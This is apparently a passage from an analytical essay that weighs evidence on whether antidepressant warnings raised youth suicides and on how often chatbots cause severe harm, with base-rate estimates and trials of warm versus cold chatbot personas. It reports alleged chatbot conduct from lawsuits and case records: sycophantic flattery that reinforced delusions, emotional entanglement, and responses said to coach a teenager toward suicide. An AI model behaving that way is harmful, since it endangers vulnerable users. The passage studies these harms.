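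Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Psychiatric News that most suicide attempts by young people don't involve psychotropic drugs, and that most poisonings with those drugs aren't suicide attempts. He added that accidental poisonings from stimulants had recently risen a great deal, so the study might have picked up growing drug misuse.

Three of the researchers, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), answered the letters in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*. They reported a check of the proxy in three of their health systems, where hospitals used the injury codes regularly. Sensitivity ranged from roughly 30% to 60%. Positive predictive value ranged from 62% to 80% among adolescents and 35% to 80% across all age groups.

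They argued that low sensitivity would not bias the result, and they were right as long as sensitivity stayed the same. Suppose the proxy catches 40% of attempts. If attempts rise from 100 to 120, the proxy rises from 40 to 48, also a 20% increase. The smaller numbers make a real change harder to detect, but they don't create a false one. If sensitivity changed around the time of the warnings, the trend would be misleading.

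A low positive predictive value is more worrying, because the cases that weren't attempts can have a trend of their own. If the old trend predicts 100 poisonings, made up of 70 attempts and 30 accidents, and 122 occur, there could have been 92 attempts and 30 accidents, or 70 attempts and 52 accidents. To explain the whole adolescent increase, accidents would have had to rise about 72% above their own trend, or between 57% and 109% across the range of predictive values reported for adolescents. That would be a large rise within two years of the warning. But if only 35% of the flagged cases among young adults were attempts, a rise of about half in the other cases would explain that group's whole increase, and young adults account for 56 of the 78 extra cases.

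As a check, Lu and colleagues' original study also counted poisonings by any drug. It still found an increase among adolescents (13.9%), but none among young adults. This also makes the adolescent finding more believable than the young adult one, although young adults had the larger and more precise increase in the main analysis.

The researchers replied to Barber and her co-authors that the national figures for emergency visits seemed to show spikes in self-harm among 10- to 17-year-olds in 2004 and 2005, but that the series was too short to support a conclusion. They also said they knew of no validation of the national survey that asks teenagers about suicide attempts. That objection is odd, because their own measure had just lost the support of two of its validators. Their point about short series is better, because a comparison without a long baseline would miss the change if attempts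 had been falling before the warnings and then stopped falling.

The most important step in the argument is that the young people in the extra cases were the same ones who had lost treatment, and nobody knows whether they were. One of the letter writers, Case, suggested splitting the analysis by antidepressant use. Lu and her co-authors reasonably refused, because the people who stopped taking antidepressants were not a random sample. If those with milder depression were the most likely to stop, for example, the remaining users would look sicker than before for that reason alone.

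### A decline that stopped

Death certificates avoid the problem of the proxy and provide enough cases, which the health plans did not. The suicide rates that Lu and colleagues give for adolescents in the plans amount to between three and nine deaths a quarter before the warnings, and between three and seven or eight afterwards. With so few deaths, an increase of a fifth would have been too small to detect. The young adults are a slightly better test, because the jump that the national study found at ages 20 to 24 would have meant about seven extra deaths a quarter in a group of 1.4 million, on top of the usual 20 or so. An increase that large should probably have been noticeable after a few years.

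The weakness of the national study is its projection that adolescent suicide rates would have kept falling. Extending the earlier decline of 0.18 per 100,000 a year from the rate of 4.2 in 2002, just before the first advisory, gives an average of about 3.2 for 2005 to 2010, the six years after the boxed warning. The estimated excess of 2,365 deaths over those years, in a population of 43 million, adds about 0.9 per 100,000 a year. The actual average must therefore have been about 4.1, slightly below the 2002 rate, so nearly all the excess in this age group depends on the assumption that the decline would have continued.

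They could still be real losses, because if something had been saving more lives each year, stopping it would lead to more deaths. But a straight line can't keep falling forever, and this one would have reached zero in about 2025. It also started near a peak, since the long rise in youth suicide had ended around 1990, and a line that starts at a peak tends to be steep. Lu and colleagues limited the problem by ending their count at 2010.

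They also looked for other explanations. Deaths from accidental injuries among adolescents kept declining, so the change was specific to suicide. They considered smartphones and the 2007–2009 recession and judged both unlikely to explain the change. They did not use older adults as a formal comparison group, partly because the warnings seemed to have reduced treatment among them too. That is reasonable, but without such a group it is hard to rule out some other cause affecting suicide nationwide.

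### Finding the date without being told it

In a changepoint analysis, the researcher supplies only the yearly figures, and the program looks for the dates at which the trend changed most clearly. An interrupted time series instead starts from a date the researcher has chosen. Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA black box suicidality warnings for antidepressants*, applied several changepoint methods to American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019.

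One method joins straight lines end to end and moves the joints until the lines fit best. For adolescents, the joints were at 1989, 2002, 2007, 2015 and 2017, and the trend turned from falling to rising in 2007. For young adults, they were at 1992, 1994, 1997, 2001 and 2013, and the trend turned upward in 2001. Another method estimates the probability of a changepoint in each year. That probability was less than 10% for adolescents in 2004 and 2005, and 5% for young adults in 2006 and 2007, around the time the FDA extended the warning to them.

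These dates matter because an interrupted time series can show an effect at a date when the trend did not change. Suppose a suicide rate starts at 15 in 1990, falls by 0.3 a year until 2001, and then stays at 11.7. A researcher who compares the years from 2005 with a 1990 to 2002 baseline will project a rate of about 10.5 for 2005 and find a jump of about 1.2. The jump will be statistically significant if the data are smooth enough, even though the trend changed well before the warning.

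However, the changepoint results don't show that the warnings were harmless. The methods often disagreed. For adolescents, the probability method pointed to changes in 1984, 1998 and 2016, none of which the line-fitting method identified, and several other methods gave wide margins of error or found no change. A search through 39 yearly figures will also miss a modest change that a test of the right year might detect. The break in 2002 is close enough to the first advisories to leave some doubt, although a change that came before the advisories is poor evidence that they caused it. Plöderl and Hengartner say they can't rule out a harmful effect, but they think any such effect was too small to distinguish from the random variation in suicide rates.

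### Choosing dates, outcomes and designs

In 2014 and 2018, Marc Stone, then at the FDA, criticised the studies of harm. As Plöderl and Hengartner summarise his argument, researchers were free to choose when the warning should have taken effect, which years to include before and after it, and which outcome to count. Each choice may be sensible and still affect the answer. For instance, Lu and colleagues counted excess deaths among young adults from 2005, while Plöderl and Hengartner expected a change in 2006 or 2007. The warning didn't cover young adults until 2007, but their use of antidepressants had already dropped, so both choices can be defended.

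Lu and colleagues defended their 2014 study well by replying that they had specified its question and methods in advance. They also stressed that poisonings had changed abruptly at the expected time. Neither point makes up for a poor proxy, but both make it less likely that they searched through many results for an alarming one.

The critics have also used evidence that depends on the years chosen. Spielmans and colleagues point out that in more recent years, youth suicides and antidepressant prescriptions rose together. Plöderl and Hengartner found that the two moved in opposite directions until 2003 and in the same direction from 2004 to 2018. The choice of period can therefore make the drugs look protective or dangerous. A rise in depression could also increase both prescriptions and suicides, without either affecting the other.

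Spielmans and Parry (2021), in *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, concede that such correlations can't establish a cause. Their main objection to the 2020 study is that treatment hardly fell and had recovered by 2009, so the fall can't have caused thousands of deaths. Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues (2021), in *Response to “Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides”*, reply by ranking research designs. They put randomised trials and interrupted time series with a comparison group at the top, time series without one in the middle, and studies without a proper baseline at the bottom. They place most of Spielmans and Parry's evidence in the bottom group.

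That ranking is a good guide to which studies deserve attention, and it counts against much of the critics' evidence. But the 2020 study of deaths ranks only in the middle, since its authors describe it as a single-group analysis. Even a high rank doesn't guarantee that a particular projection is right. Soumerai and his co-authors also argue that policymakers should bear the burden of proof when others suspect a policy of doing harm. A reader can accept that rule for regulators and still think the harm is unproven.

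### The exchange of 2026

The argument resumed with *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, published in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute policy journal. Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026) write that the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 has tripled since 2001–2005, and ask the FDA to remove the boxed warning and, if necessary, put the information in a less prominent part of the label. They think doctors avoided diagnosing depression because they feared malpractice suits. They repeat the figures of 2,365 and 3,593 excess deaths without saying that these assume the earlier decline would have continued.

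*In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026) replied that the timing didn't fit the claim that the warnings had led to more suicides. Hammad had led the FDA's analysis of the paediatric trials, so he was partly defending his own work. Prescribing to young people fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007. Over the same period, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14 and 30% among girls aged 15 to 19, and by 29% and 13% among boys of the same ages. The earlier downward trend was about 4% a year. Suicide rates among people aged 55 to 64 rose between 2005 and 2007.

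These figures count most against the theory that the warnings caused deaths straight away. They make the warnings look somewhat better than they should, because 2004 was an unusually bad year for adolescent suicide, and rates often fall after such a year anyway. Stone and his colleagues also caution that yearly changes in the youngest group are unreliable. Even so, it is hard to see how less treatment could have caused many additional deaths while deaths were falling this fast.

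The later increase also fits the theory poorly. Prescribing had returned to its earlier level by about 2011, and it grew by 43% among 12- to 17-year-olds between 2016 and 2022. Yet suicide among girls began to rise steeply in 2013–14. Among boys, it peaked in 2017–18 and had fallen by about 30% by 2024, even though prescribing had followed a similar course in both sexes.

Reduced advertising is a rival explanation for the fall in prescribing. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad report that drug companies cut their spending on antidepressant promotion by about 35%, or $800 million, between 2004 and 2006, as popular brands lost their patents. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, which is consistent with either a cut in advertising or spillover from the warning.

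They also argue, less convincingly, that a change in prescribing could affect few of the people who die by suicide, because only about 30% of them had contact with mental health services in the year before. But if the warnings frightened families away from doctors, some of the harm would be among people with no such contact.

*Barriers to Care Remain*, the rejoinder by Khan and colleagues (2026), accepts that a direct causal link is difficult to establish. It suggests that the effect was delayed because pharmacies may keep dispensing old stock with old labels for months or years. This explanation conflicts with the other evidence for harm. Prescribing fell at once, and Lu and colleagues reported an immediate jump in poisonings and deaths. If the harm began only in 2007 or later, those jumps must have had some other cause.

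Both sides also cite Europe, where labels advise against antidepressants for most patients under 18 but carry no boxed warning, and where youth suicide has mostly been stable or falling. Stone and his co-authors conclude that a stricter warning did no harm, while Khan and his co-authors conclude that a less alarming one did no harm. The European figures fit both accounts equally well.

Khan and his co-authors say the only way to find out whether the boxed warning led to more suicide attempts and deaths is to remove it and see whether the rates change. That would be another before-and-after comparison with no control group, so researchers could still disagree about what would have happened if the warning had stayed. They have a stronger case when they complain that the FDA's trial data are still not open to independent analysis. Khan asked Stone for the data on adults in 2005–06 and was refused.

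### Whether treatment prevents suicide in the young

Population figures can show that suicides rose in a country as prescriptions fell, but not whether the people who died had gone without a prescription. Studies that follow individual patients can test this. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, reviewed 13 studies from 2005 to 2024, most of which followed individual patients. They warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a population also holds for the individuals in it.

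Patient-level studies are also hard to interpret because doctors give antidepressants to sicker people, so a higher suicide rate among users may reflect their illness rather than the drug. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but most exclude anyone who is actively suicidal. With those reservations, Dawson and Pies conclude that antidepressants seem to protect adults against suicide, and that they don't increase deaths by suicide in younger people.

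For young people, then, the evidence on antidepressants is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they prevent deaths, and the trials suggest some short-term risk. Stone and his co-authors describe an FDA analysis of 372 trials with 99,231 adults, in which the odds of a suicide attempt among those under 25 were 2.3 times as high on a drug as on placebo. If antidepressants had little effect on deaths among young people, a fall in prescribing alone would not have caused many deaths. Losing psychotherapy and contact with a doctor could still have caused many, but no study has separated those effects from the effect of losing the drugs.

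### A new boxed warning in Britain

Regulators have acted while the dispute continues. On 15 October 2026 Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that antidepressant patient leaflets would carry a boxed warning directing patients to the information on suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It also expects manufacturers to put a card in or on the medicine box for patients and carers, explaining when and how to get help. Starting in 2027, patients will receive another leaflet at the first appointment where antidepressants are discussed, and people already taking the drugs will get it too.

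The agency's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said that the aim "is not to discourage use", that the benefits outweigh the risks for the vast majority, and that nobody should stop taking the medicine without talking to a professional first. The new leaflet is to cover benefits as well as risks, which is an improvement on a warning that reached many American families through headlines. But the FDA didn't intend to discourage treatment either, and treatment still declined. We would need data on prescriptions, appointments and self-harm, with a baseline from before the change, to know whether the British approach works better.

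US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has announced a campaign of education and policy changes to reduce reliance on antidepressants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump admin HHS moves to curb ‘overmedicalization’ on antidepressants*. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, fears that people who need medication will refuse to consider it. In The New Republic's *RFK Jr.’s War on Antidepressants Could Have Dire Consequences*, she compared the current mood to that of the early 2000s, when the FDA issued its first warnings.

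### How strong the evidence is for each claim

| Claim about the period after the warnings | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Young people received less treatment for depression | Strong for a fall, moderate for the warnings and publicity as its main cause | Drug companies were cutting promotion at the same time |
| Doctors did not monitor young patients more closely | Limited | Only one study measured it, against a very demanding schedule |
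| More young people attempted suicide | Weak, though better for adolescents than for young adults | The proxy includes many cases that were not attempts, and other national data showed no clear increase |
| More young people died by suicide because of the warnings | Very weak | The estimate depends on a continued decline, and deaths fell in the first three years |

The evidence that the warnings prevented suicidal behaviour is no better. In the trials, the drugs added roughly one or two cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per hundred young patients. If all of the roughly 7,600 adolescents missing from the prescription records in late 2006 had been about to start a drug, avoiding it would have spared between 76 and 152 of them such an episode. Many of those episodes would not have led to a hospital visit, so the health plans' records might not show a benefit of that size.

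## Estimating how often chatbots cause severe harm

When a family blames a lab's chatbot for a death, the lab has transcripts of some conversations, complaints from users and relatives, lawsuits, and its own usage data. Unlike the FDA, it has no placebo-controlled trials. It needs to estimate how many people came to serious harm who would have been safe without the chatbot.

### The lawsuits and their allegations

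In one of the earlier wrongful-death suits, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III (Fortune, 2025). The family reached a mediated settlement, according to News Radio 96.7's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Other families also sued, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

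Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son towards suicide, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue for the sake of engagement. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court filing, OpenAI says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

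More plaintiffs sued over GPT-4o in November 2025, directly blaming its persona. One of their lawyers said that OpenAI had designed the model "to emotionally entangle users" (Fortune, 2025). According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, California has since brought many of these cases together before one court in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o is a defective product. Swift wrote in July 2026 that the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In April 2026, a judge refused to pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

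*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 NPR had found more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms, most of them about ChatGPT. But the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Of the thirteen complaints that followed in October, eight came from states and mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. These eight share lawyers and, as Bernard and Hendrix note, large identical passages. A ninth complaint concerns the collection of children's data, and only the remaining four are about injuries to named individuals.

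One of those four is about Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026) says he had no history of mental health problems, and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him he could not have a good life. Two of the other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. No court has yet tested these claims.

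### Case collections and the prominence of GPT-4o

The largest public collection of cases belongs to the Human Line Project, a support group for people whose lives have been disrupted by chatbot-related delusions. It had 350 cases by March 2026, according to Futurism, and 414 from 31 countries by May, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Irish Tech News quotes a Guardian article from March that counted 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests among the group's stories. Some of these people may also appear in the lawsuits and in newspaper investigations, so adding the totals together could count them more than once.

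GPT-4o comes up often in these accounts, and Futurism notes that it was the model in the vast majority of the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. But GPT-4o was for a long time the default in the most popular chatbot, so it could account for most cases without being more dangerous than other models. If 90% of known cases involved GPT-4o and it also handled 90% of long, emotional conversations, its rate of cases would be the same as its rivals'. If it handled only 60% of those conversations, its share of cases would be 1.5 times its share of use (90 divided by 60), compared with 0.25 times for the other models (10 divided by 40), a sixfold difference. Outsiders can't do this calculation because they don't know how much people used each model for such conversations, but OpenAI could do it for its own models.

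### What a transcript adds to a count

Suppose two men go into hospital, each believing that he has made a discovery that will save the world. One already believed this when he told the chatbot, and he persisted even though it questioned the belief every time. The other began by asking an ordinary question about mathematics. The chatbot called his idea historic, and when he asked whether he might be fooling himself, it assured him that he wasn't. A count of delusions involving a chatbot would include both men. The transcripts show that only the second man's chatbot made a mistake that the lab could correct, which was sycophancy.

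A transcript can also support more than one account of a case. Raine's transcript contains both the many suggestions to seek help that OpenAI cites and the messages that his parents' lawyers cite. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line repeatedly and still do harm in other messages, so the lab has to read the messages around each suggestion and check whether the chatbot's manner changed as the conversations grew longer.

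The transcript leaves out most of the person's life, however. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman who developed delusions during immersive chatbot use. Hers is probably the first such clinical case reported in a peer-reviewed journal. Her psychiatrists say it shows that people with no history of psychosis can develop these delusions. But someone with no recorded history may still have a family history of psychosis, or may have been taking stimulants or going without sleep.

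Mental illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and may have only a chatbot to talk to at four in the morning. Heavy use is then an early symptom of the mania. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in milder problems. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

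Transcripts of harmful conversations should also be compared with transcripts of conversations that ended well. The 19 logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* came from users who reported harm, or from their relatives. If flattery appeared in 80% of such logs but also in 75% of equally long conversations that ended well, the 80% figure would be weak evidence that flattery caused the harm. A lab can draw the comparison sample from its own records, subject to its privacy rules, and should do so before deciding which part of the persona to change.

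### How many users would die anyway

Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its 800 million weekly users of late 2025 died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would do so in a year.

This estimate is probably too low, because the worldwide rate includes young children, who rarely die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT. Leaving out children under 13, roughly a fifth of the world's population, raises the rate to about 11 per 100,000 and the expected deaths to about 90,000. With a billion users, the expected deaths would be about 112,000.

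Users' ages matter too. At the American suicide rates that Lu and colleagues reported for 2017, about 720 of every ten million users aged 10 to 19 would die by suicide each year, compared with about 1,700 of every ten million aged 20 to 24. A lab that knows roughly how old its users are and where they live can multiply the size of each group by its suicide rate and add up the results. This would be much better than using one rate for the whole world.

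Ninety thousand deaths a year is about 1,700 a week. Most of these weekly users would have used ChatGPT within days of their deaths. Some would have talked to it about how they felt, and some of their families would find the conversations. A lab should therefore expect to hear of such cases even if its chatbot has never harmed anyone.

But this doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless. The known deaths are a tiny fraction of 90,000, but they include only the cases that relatives discovered and made public. If the chatbot increased suicides among its users by 1%, it would cause 900 deaths a year. National statistics would not reveal them, because merely changing the assumed suicide rate from 11.25 to 11 per 100,000 changes the expected total by 2,000. The calculation shows only that a death soon after a conversation is weak evidence by itself, and that any argument that the chatbot contributed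 has to rest mostly on the content of the conversation.

### OpenAI's figures and the problem of rare conditions

The best-known figures on troubled users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
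|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that later measurements may not be directly comparable. The figures count users who show these signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. Someone who was already planning suicide and told ChatGPT about it counts in the second row even if the conversation helped.

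Such conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem can distort the estimate of 0.07%, which is 700 people in a million users. If OpenAI's system wrongly flags only 0.05% of people who are well, about 500 of those 700 are false positives and 200 are true cases, a positive predictive value of 29%. If the system also catches 80% of true cases, there are 250 in the million, so the true share is 0.025%, or 200,000 users a week instead of 560,000.

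The error can also go the other way. If the system wrongly flags just 0.01% of people who are well, about 600 of the 700 are true cases. But if it catches only half of all true cases, because many people describe their beliefs calmly or never mention them, there are 1,200 in the million, or 960,000 users a week. The general formula is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

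OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its system, so readers can't make this correction. A lab can estimate the false positives by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases take more work to find. In the last example, only about six of every 10,000 unflagged users would be true cases, so clinicians would have to read a great many ordinary conversations to find enough for an estimate.

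### Publicity and the number of reports

Complaints can rise while harm stays the same or falls, because publicity changes what people notice and report. Take the antidepressant warnings as an example. The FDA collects voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Suppose 1,000 young people a year become suicidal while taking an antidepressant, and doctors report 2% of those cases, so the FDA receives 20 reports. After months of headlines, doctors who would once have blamed the depression suspect the drug, and the share of cases they report rises to 6%. If prescribing has meanwhile fallen by a fifth, there are only 800 cases, but the FDA receives 48 reports. Anyone who judged the warning by those reports would wrongly conclude that it had more than doubled the number of cases.

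Those numbers are invented, but researchers have seen signs of the same thing with chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records that found a clear increase over time in mentions of possibly harmful chatbot use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. The Human Line Project's count rose from 350 to 414 cases after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, so some of the added cases may be older episodes reported by people who had only recently heard of the group.

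A lab can reduce this problem by sorting cases by when the trouble began instead of when someone reported it. If the lab suddenly receives many complaints in 2026 about episodes from 2024, people have become more willing to report, and a similar increase in complaints about recent episodes may be weak evidence that harm has become more common. The lab can also check whether complaints about an unrelated fault rose at the same time.

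### Evidence from clinics and surveys

The Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. Eleven of those cases involved delusions and six involved suicidality or self-harm. The team also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, but that isn't a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard believes the true number is much higher. He also thinks chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but accepts that the study can't establish causation.

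"AI psychosis" is a media label, not a diagnosis, and psychiatrists have tried to distinguish its possible meanings. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes a scheme by John Torous and two co-authors, based on the part a chatbot plays in a patient's delusions. The chatbot can be a catalyst that helps set off the delusions, an amplifier that strengthens existing ideas, a co-author that develops them with the patient, or the object that the delusions are about. Someone who believes that an AI is sending coded messages, for example, may never have used one. Torous says that what emergency departments and clinics see "seems very different" from what worries the popular press.

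*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* applied these categories to records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 73 patients with psychosis and a relevant mention of AI, the raters judged that 28 had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. A simple keyword count would therefore have overstated the number of cases, since more than half of these patients were not judged to have AI psychosis. In the AI psychosis group, the chatbot was most often an amplifier (64.3% of patients). In the same group, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups.

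That last figure could mean that chatbots are most dangerous when psychosis is just beginning. It could also reflect age, since people in a first episode tend to be younger, and younger people use chatbots more. The timing of the AI psychosis cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. The researchers note that most of the cases appeared after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which they call a more sycophantic model. But more than half of the study period came after that date, as did much of the growth in chatbot use and press coverage.

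Surveys produce far higher numbers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That rate is hard to reconcile with the rarity of such cases in clinics unless most of the incidents did little damage or many of the answers were careless. Some teenagers might have counted a dark joke from a role-playing character, or a reply that failed to object. But even if only a tenth of the answers are accurate, about 1.5% of those surveyed had this experience, which would still make it common.

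Neither set of clinical records included similar people who stayed well, so the records can't show how much chatbot use raises the risk. A case-control study could estimate this. Researchers might take 200 people in a first psychotic episode and 400 people of the same age and sex without psychosis, and ask how many had spent long nights talking to a chatbot. If 40 people in each group had, that would be 20% of the patients and 10% of the others, an odds ratio of 2.25. Heavy use could itself be a symptom, but chat logs are dated, so counting only conversations from before the first symptoms would help rule that out. For suicide, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users over time and record their chatbot use, suicidal thoughts and treatment.

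### A low, central and high estimate

A lab has to decide what to do before those studies are done, but it can write down which assumptions would make the harm small or large. For suicide, it can multiply the number of users who die by suicide each year by three proportions.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who die by suicide in a year | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Share who had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts | 2% | 5% | 15% |
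| Share of those who received a harmful response | 2% | 9% | 23% |
| Share of those who would otherwise have lived | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Deaths attributable to the chatbot | about 2 | about 40 | about 930 |

The central and high values for harmful responses come from OpenAI's October 2025 tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its new model fell short of the desired behaviour in 9% of them and the previous model in 23%. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad responses, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower. A response can also fall short without being harmful. But someone who returns every night has many chances to receive a bad response. The other two shares are guesses used only to show the method.

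A lab can check what each estimate implies against what it knows. The low estimate implies that nearly all the people in the wrongful-death suits would have died anyway. That may be true of many of them, but the transcripts make it hard to believe of all of them. The high estimate implies that the suits cover a small fraction of the deaths chatbots caused, which is possible if most families never see the conversations. None of the estimates subtracts deaths that the chatbot prevented. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that a small proportion of users say an AI companion stopped them from attempting suicide, but cautions that feeling helped doesn't prove a chatbot is safe.

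The same method works for psychosis, but counting only new cases would miss much of the harm. If chatbots mostly amplify delusions that have already begun, as the Vanderbilt records suggest, the harm is longer or more severe episodes, so the lab should estimate extra weeks of illness or extra hospital stays.

The high estimate for suicide is about 500 times the low one, and the share of responses that are harmful contributes more to that gap than any other factor. It is also the easiest factor for the lab to measure, by having clinicians read a random sample of real conversations in which users mention suicidal thoughts. A lab considering a persona change also needs to estimate what share of those harmful responses the new persona would avoid. If a less sycophantic chatbot would avoid half of them, the central estimate implies about 20 fewer deaths a year.

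## Estimating what warmth gives users and what it costs them

Making a chatbot cooler might spare some users a crisis, but it would also take warmth away from everyone else, some of whom may value it. Trials can measure that loss much better than they can measure rare harms, because an effect that reaches most users will show up among one or two thousand volunteers. The most useful trials randomly assign some people a warmer chatbot and others a cooler one. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of a persona change, because users would still have a chatbot after the change.

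### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran the trial that most closely matches the choice a lab faces. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed that it cared about the friendship, while the coldest was formal and distant.

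They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the direction in which those numbers move as replies become more relationship-seeking. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. They used five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model (Llama-3.1-70B) unchanged. In a separate test with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with the setting and the replies stayed coherent.

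The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be zero) |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 |
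| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People enjoyed the warm versions more but were no healthier for it. Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connection. The margins of error are narrow enough to make an average gain in emotional health of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. A gain of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. A lab that made its chatbot less warm would therefore probably not make its average user noticeably more depressed within a month. But these volunteers had not chosen their chatbot or spent a year confiding in it, and people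 who have done so might lose more.

The enjoyment also faded. In the first conversation, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more than they did at first. The lift in mood shrank too, while sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions.

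Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research, where people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and calculated that there would be one additional case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For a warm chatbot used for emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11. These results are weaker evidence of dependence than they may sound, because the classification relies on trends in a few ratings over four weeks. Most of the growth in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it.

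Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. When the researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, the typical 2025 model scored about +0.28, so a modest cut in warmth from there would probably reduce both enjoyment and attachment. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) found a similar peak when 150 people planned a trip with a chatbot that expressed a low, medium or high level of personality. Participants rated the medium version more intelligent and more likeable than the other two. However, that experiment changed five personality traits at once, so it shows little about warmth alone.

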